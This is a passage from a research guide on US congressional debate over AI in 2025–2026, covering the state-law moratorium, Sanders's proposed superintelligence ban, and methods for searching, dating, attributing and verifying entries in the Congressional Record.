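No one answered Sanders. Moreno spoke next and asked for consent to move to other business, and the following item in the Record is a tribute to the football kicker Adam Vinatieri. The speech is excellent evidence of Sanders's views in early 2026, but not of whether he persuaded anyone.

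### Preemption after July 2025

The argument over state AI laws continued after the 99-1 vote. Late in 2025, supporters of preemption tried to attach it to the defense bill, the same bill Durbin had wanted to use for deepfakes. In December, Markey introduced a bill against the president's executive order on state AI laws. An executive order is not a proceeding of Congress, so it enters the Record only if a member talks about it or has it printed. Leaders also negotiate much of a defense bill in private, and a provision they drop then may never come to a vote.

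A bill promoted in a speech may make little progress in Congress. Markey recommended his AI Civil Rights Act during the moratorium fight, but in February 2026 the law firm Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* still listed it as only introduced.

### Safety proposals in and out of the chamber

Some of the most important AI proposals of 2026 first appeared away from the floor. At a hearing on July 30, Amy Klobuchar said that she and Majority Leader Thune would move a bill on AI risks right after the August recess (Whitford 2026, *US AI bill on horizon with Senate leader as cosponsor*). By September 10, Cruz had joined them, but the three had not yet released their draft. Semafor quoted Cruz's post on X about "legislation to address catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats."

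Thune controls the Senate's schedule, and Cruz had written the Senate's version of the moratorium. Their involvement suggests that some Republicans who opposed state rules were open to federal rules for the worst risks. However, outsiders could not read the draft, so it is weak evidence of what those rules would have been.

Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced a safety bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, on September 29, 2025. It would set up a program to assess advanced AI systems, including any that might modify themselves to escape human control. The Senate sent it to the Commerce Committee. LegisLetter's page on the bill, *S. 2938*, showed no floor debate as of June 2026.

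Mark Warner of Virginia, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, presented a set of AI bills on the Senate floor on July 21, 2026, on subjects including infrastructure, competition, safety and preparing workers for economic change. *On the Senate Floor, Warner Unveils Comprehensive AI Agenda* (2026), a release from his office, summarizes the speech and links to video of it. The release is good evidence that he gave the speech, but quotations should come from the Record or the recording, because an office picks the passages it wants reporters to use.

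### Sanders and the proposed ban on superintelligence

On September 3, Sanders went beyond a halt to data centers and called for a permanent ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and a pause in advanced AI development. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) described him as the first prominent American politician to propose an outright ban. His bill followed on September 23 and would also create a Cabinet-level department to police the industry, according to Barrett's *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026).

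He argued for both measures on the Senate floor in December. *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (Giella, 2026) quotes him as saying that AI was a "national emergency" and could "threaten the very existence of humanity." He compared AI companies to a toy manufacturer that the government would investigate because its products injured children, and complained that Congress let developers work without basic safeguards. He also pointed to the November elections, when voters approved 46 of 47 measures restricting data centers. Those results are evidence of opposition to data centers, but weaker evidence of opposition to superintelligence, since a voter may just not want a large building and a higher electricity bill.

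Sanders admitted that the experts' fears might be misplaced, but said he would "rather be safe than sorry." Human survival, one of his several concerns in February, had become his main one by December.

The date of the speech needs checking, because Giella puts it on a Tuesday, but Curi (2026), in *Bernie Sanders to declare AI a national emergency*, announced it that morning for Wednesday, December 2. The December 2 issue is the first place to look.

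Sanders's declaration had no legal force because only a president can declare a national emergency (Gioino, 2026, *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*). Gioino expects Sanders to try again in January 2027 with a Senate majority, though he would still have to persuade that majority to support a ban.

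## How to search the Record and check what it says

A reader can find out whether Sanders gave his December 2026 speech on Tuesday, December 1, or Wednesday, December 2, by searching govinfo for everything in the Record under his name on those days. The query is `collection:crec member:sanders publishdate:range(2026-12-01, 2026-12-02)`. The word before each colon is an operator, which limits the search to one kind of information, such as a name or a date.

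### Govinfo and Congress.gov

Two free government websites carry the daily edition. Govinfo has it from 1994, and keeps the bound edition and the yearly Index as separate collections. Congress.gov, the Library of Congress's website on legislation, has it from 1995. Congress.gov has fewer search filters than govinfo, mainly date, section and member, but its page for each bill or amendment lists what happened to it, often with page numbers in the Record. Congress.gov is the better starting point for someone who knows the bill, and govinfo for someone who has only a phrase, a name or a vote number.

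The guide to the Record on govinfo lists dozens of operators. These are the most useful for following an AI debate:

| Operator | What it finds | Caution |
|---|---|---|
| `collection:crec` | The daily edition | Leaves out the bound edition and the Index |
| `member:markey` | Documents in which a member spoke or voted | Not limited to speeches |
| `section:senate` | One section of the Record | The other values are `house`, `extensions` and `dailydigest` |
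| `publishdate:range(2025-06-30, 2025-07-01)` | Issues between two dates | Uses the date of the issue, not the hour of the event |
| `amendnumber:2814` | References to a numbered amendment | Numbers start again with each Congress |
| `votenumber:363` | A roll-call vote | Each chamber has its own numbers, which start again each session |
| `memberno:tillis` | Documents in which a member voted no | Covers every vote in the document |

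Govinfo also has a citation search for readers who already know the volume and page. In the guide's example, the search looks for a document that starts on the page entered, so a page from the middle of a long debate may not work.

Its web addresses follow a pattern, so a reader who knows the date can often go directly to an issue. Each issue has an identifier made of CREC and the date, such as CREC-2025-06-30. Adding "-senate" gives the whole Senate section, and adding "-dailydigest" gives the Digest. A single document's identifier also includes the part of the issue and the page where the document starts, as in CREC-2025-06-03-pt1-PgS3193. If several documents start on the same page, those after the first also have a number at the end.

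The Index is slower but good for browsing. It lists pages by member and by subject, in entries such as "S3193 [3JN]," which means page S3193 in the issue of June 3. A bullet after a page number apparently marks a statement that nobody delivered on the floor.

AI bills can be hard to find in the Index, because its compilers describe them in their own words. Markey reintroduced his AI Civil Rights Act on December 2, 2025, according to *Jayapal, Markey, Clarke, Lee Reintroduce AI Civil Rights Act* (2025), a release from Representative Pramila Jayapal's office. The Index lists his bill from that date under the Federal Trade Commission, as one to "establish protections for individual rights relative to computational algorithms." It lists his bill against the president's executive order on state AI laws under "Technology." A reader may therefore need to look through several headings to find everything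 on AI, and the main *TECHNOLOGY* heading also has long lists of pages on cryptocurrency.

### Finding the moratorium vote

A reader who remembers that the Senate voted on a moratorium on state AI laws in the summer of 2025 can look for the page by searching `moratorium "artificial intelligence" collection:crec section:senate` with a date range around the end of June. This should find the debate, because Cruz used both terms when he withdrew his amendment.

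The same words are less useful in the Daily Digest. Its entry for Blackburn's amendment reads "to strike the section relating to support for artificial intelligence," and neither that entry nor the one for Cruz's amendment includes the word "moratorium." The text of Cruz's amendment uses "temporary pause." The Congressional Record's text of the debate misspells "artificial" in the line that states the amendment's purpose.

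Searching by amendment or vote number avoids these problems. Searching for `collection:crec congress:119 amendnumber:2814` should bring up the debate on Blackburn's amendment and other references to it, such as the list of added cosponsors on page S4084. Searching for `collection:crec section:senate congress:119 session:1 votenumber:363` should bring up the roll call. The 119th Congress covers 2025 and 2026, with its first session in 2025.

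Only the printed roll call shows how a senator voted on a particular amendment. Adding `memberno:tillis` to the search cannot confirm that Tillis cast the only vote against, because govinfo's fields describe whole documents, and this one contains all 43 roll-call votes that the Senate took on H.R. 1 in that sitting, numbers 330 to 372. A senator who voted no on any of them should match. Cruz voted to strike the moratorium, but in the next roll call he opposed an amendment on wind and solar power, a vote that the Senate Press Gallery (2025) log lists as party-line. A search for `memberno:cruz votenumber:363` should therefore find the same document, which could mislead a reader into thinking that he voted to keep the moratorium.

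The quickest way to find the vote is through the Digest for June 30. Page D678 lists Blackburn's amendment with the tally, the vote number and the page, S4068. After checking that page in the PDF, the reader can cite the vote as 171 Cong. Rec. S4068 (daily ed. June 30, 2025). The whole exchange is on pages S4066–68.

### A July 1 vote in the June 30 issue

According to the Senate Press Gallery, Cruz spoke at 4:04 a.m. on July 1. The roll call began at 4:09, and the result came at 4:24. The sitting had begun the previous day and lasted until 12:37 that afternoon, so all of it is in the June 30 issue.

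A search limited to July 1 can therefore miss the vote, even though news stories and Blackburn's press release give that date. The clearest warning is the Digest's Senate heading, which covers the "Calendar Days of Monday, June 30, 2025, and Tuesday, July 1, 2025." A writer can keep June 30 in the citation and give July 1 in the text as the date of the vote.

Govinfo's guide is inconsistent about how issues are dated. Near the top, it says an issue's date is the date of the proceedings, but its table of search fields defines the publication date as the day the document first became available to the public. The second definition would put the June 30 issue in July, since the production stamp on its Digest reads 7:51 a.m. on July 2. The dates in the identifiers follow the first definition. Searching a range of two or three days is safer than relying on either definition.

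The press gallery's log also helps readers find a speech on video, because the Senate's pages lack the time marks printed in the House section. Blackburn must have spoken between 4:04 and 4:09, so a viewer needs to watch only about five minutes. The log has small errors of its own, such as an entry among the late-morning votes that reads 11:18 p.m., which must mean a.m.

### The speech under Merkley's name

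The June 3 speech against the moratorium is harder to find by name. The PDF of the Congressional Record (2025) for that day and the text on Congress.gov both list it under "Mr. MERKLEY," Jeff Merkley of Oregon, but the speaker says, "I authored the AI Civil Rights Act," which is Markey's bill.

Markey's office supplied better evidence the same day. Its press release, *Markey Blasts Republican Efforts to Ban State AI Regulation* (2025), announced that he had spoken on the Senate floor, linked to a video and included an excerpt from his prepared remarks. The excerpt matches the printed speech almost line by line, and the small differences are the kind a speaker makes when working from a script. For example, "a sledgehammer over the scalpel" in the release is "a sledgehammer over a scalpel" in the Record, and Markey's "open" door is "wide open." A later release, *Senator Markey Statement on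 Trump Executive Order*, repeated that he gave the speech.

Together, these documents leave little doubt that Markey was the speaker. The two surnames are easy to confuse, but none of the documents shows how the mistake happened. The video would show who was speaking.

The Congressional Record Index for 2025 repeats the error, listing Markey's speech under *MERKLEY, JEFF (a Senator from Oregon)*. The speech appears there under three headings. The budget listing, for H.R. 1, fits what Markey said. The AI listing describes the subject as "procurement, development, and use," which the speech was not about. The listing under the National Telecommunications and Information Administration concerns broadband money and the moratorium, but Markey never mentioned broadband, and the House text he was attacking did not tie the two together. For June 3, *MARKEY, EDWARD J. (a Senator from Massachusetts)*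 lists only a tribute to Sean Moore. A reader who looks up Markey in the Index will therefore miss his main speech on the subject, and a search for `member:markey` will probably not find it either.

In November 2025, the magazine Congressional Digest reprinted the speech in its issue *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), with a short biography of Merkley. The magazine lists the AI Civil Rights Act as S. 5152. Senate bill numbers had only reached S. 2207 by June 30, 2025, so that number must come from an earlier Congress. Looking up the sponsor of S. 5152 in that Congress would have exposed the mistake.

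### How corrections work

Members have 30 days after a daily issue to send in corrections for the permanent edition, and they can revise only once, according to the Joint Committee on Printing's rules.

GPO also corrects the online daily edition. Its archived page on online corrections describes how it did this for issues from 2005 to 2008. It changed both the text and the PDF, and kept the original wording in a note. In the PDF, readers could see the note by moving the cursor over a yellow mark. GPO also printed the corrections in the Index for people who used paper copies. Recent issues have similar notes. For example, a note in the Record's Digest for June 24, 2025, gives both the original vote number, 323, and the corrected one, 324.

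GPO compiles the corrections into lists, and the Congressional Record (2025) list for February has several that would matter to a researcher. Page S1117 gave a rejected amendment's number as 984 instead of 198, which could mislead anyone searching by number. GPO changed the name on a tribute from "Mr. THOMPSON" to "Mr. THOMPSON of California" because the House has more than one Thompson. It also changed the date of the Congressional Budget Act in a senator's point of order from 1973 to 1974. That error may have been the reporter's or the senator's.

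Another correction shows why a reader may want to see the original wording. Page H514 originally had the chair introducing Sarah McBride of Delaware, a transgender woman, as "the gentlewoman." GPO changed this to "the gentleman from Delaware, Mr. McBride," and added the name of the member presiding, Mary Miller of Illinois. The list gives no reason for the change, but GPO was probably restoring what Miller had said, which a reader could check against the recording.

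The June 3 speech has no correction note in either the PDF or the Congress.gov text. GPO digitally signed the PDF on October 6, 2025, so the wrong name was still there four months after the speech. The signature certifies that nobody has altered the file since GPO released it, not that the name is right. GPO's list of corrections for June 2025 is also worth checking, as is the bound edition when it appears.

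Members sometimes raise corrections on the floor, and the Index collects these under the heading "Congressional Record." In the 2026 Index, that heading lists a Senate correction from February 26 (page S715) and a House ruling from June 3 about striking Representative Max Miller's words (page H3817).

### Checking quotations against the video

Blackburn's short speech on the moratorium exists in at least two slightly different versions. The Congressional Record has "This body has proven that they cannot legislate on emerging technology." Andrews's report for the privacy association IAPP, *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law moratorium as compromise falls through*, has "This body has proven it cannot legislate on emerging technology." The Record later has "But do you know who has passed it?" as a separate sentence, while Andrews joins it to the previous sentence and drops the "do."

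The Record's version of the first sentence may be closer to what she said. Official reporters can tidy a speaker's grammar but have little reason to make it worse, and the Record's "this body" followed by "they" is the less tidy wording. A journalist typing from a live broadcast could easily have corrected it. This is only a guess, and comparing two written versions can't confirm it. The differences hardly affect her meaning, so most writers can quote the Record and cite the page. Anyone studying her exact words would need to watch the video.

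Press releases need more care because they may contain words that nobody spoke on the floor. *Blackburn Leads Effort to Remove AI Moratorium from Big Beautiful Bill* (2025), a release from Blackburn's office, has a written statement followed by a link to her floor remarks. Her warning about large technology companies exploiting children comes from the written statement and is not in the Record. She also wrote that Congress could not block the states until it had passed "federally preemptive legislation." This is good evidence that she would accept some form of preemption, but a writer should cite the release rather than the debate.

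A release can also exaggerate a senator's part in events. In its later statement on the executive order, Senator Markey's office described the amendment that removed the moratorium as "led by" Markey, Cantwell and Blackburn. The clerk named only Blackburn and Cantwell when Blackburn called it up, and the three cosponsors listed on page S4084 do not include Markey. He had campaigned against the moratorium for weeks, but those pages do not support the claim that he led the amendment.

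### Counting mentions of AI

A count of documents that mention AI would give the moratorium vote the same weight as a one-page tribute that mentions AI in passing. Adding up the length of those documents would overstate how much was said about AI. The moratorium debate and vote take up about two pages of a document on H.R. 1, but this method would count all 38 pages, most of them about subjects such as Medicaid, taxes and energy.

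Counting the words themselves is more precise, but the result depends heavily on how people draft legislation. Amendment 2602 uses "artificial intelligence" about 30 times, mostly because it repeats the phrase "artificial intelligence models, artificial intelligence systems, or automated decision systems." Cruz used the term once in his speech, and Blackburn said "AI" instead. The clerk reported the amendment by number, so nobody read its text aloud. A simple count would therefore overstate how much the speakers talked about AI.

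Shorter search terms create false matches. A search for "AI", for example, can return health legislation that uses "AI/AN" to mean American Indian and Alaska Native. It can also miss speeches about deepfakes or biased algorithms that never use the term. Researchers should read a sample of the results before they trust a total.

With those precautions, a count can show whether members are raising AI more often than they used to. The researcher should use the same terms throughout and adjust for how much text the Record printed in each period. Separating speeches from amendments also helps, as does leaving out the Digest, which repeats events from the other sections. The count will not show what members think, because Markey's attack on the moratorium and Cruz's defense of it both add to the total.

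Published counts need the same check. A count that includes bills and committee reports as well as floor proceedings may rise because members are introducing more bills, even if they aren't debating AI any more often.

For larger projects, govinfo has an API, a service that lets a computer program request documents directly. Because each issue's identifier contains its date, a program can work through a whole year in order. Researchers can also use a parsed dataset, in which software has already divided the Record into speeches and labeled each with a speaker. This largely solves the problem of the 38-page document, but software that takes names from the printed page will still attribute Markey's speech to Merkley. A researcher can first test a dataset on known pages, such as S3193, which has the wrong name, and S4067, which includes amendment text that nobody read aloud.

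### A checklist for quoting an entry

1. Find out whether the member spoke the words. Look in the PDF for a bullet or a change of typeface, and remember that an unmarked Senate passage may still be an insertion.
2. Confirm who spoke. If the speaker mentions a bill, a state or a committee as their own, check that it fits the printed name.
3. Confirm when it happened. If the chamber sat past midnight, look at the Digest's heading and the press gallery's log.
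4. Note which edition the page number comes from, and look for a correction note.
5. Watch the video if the argument depends on exact wording, on who was speaking or on whether other members heard it.
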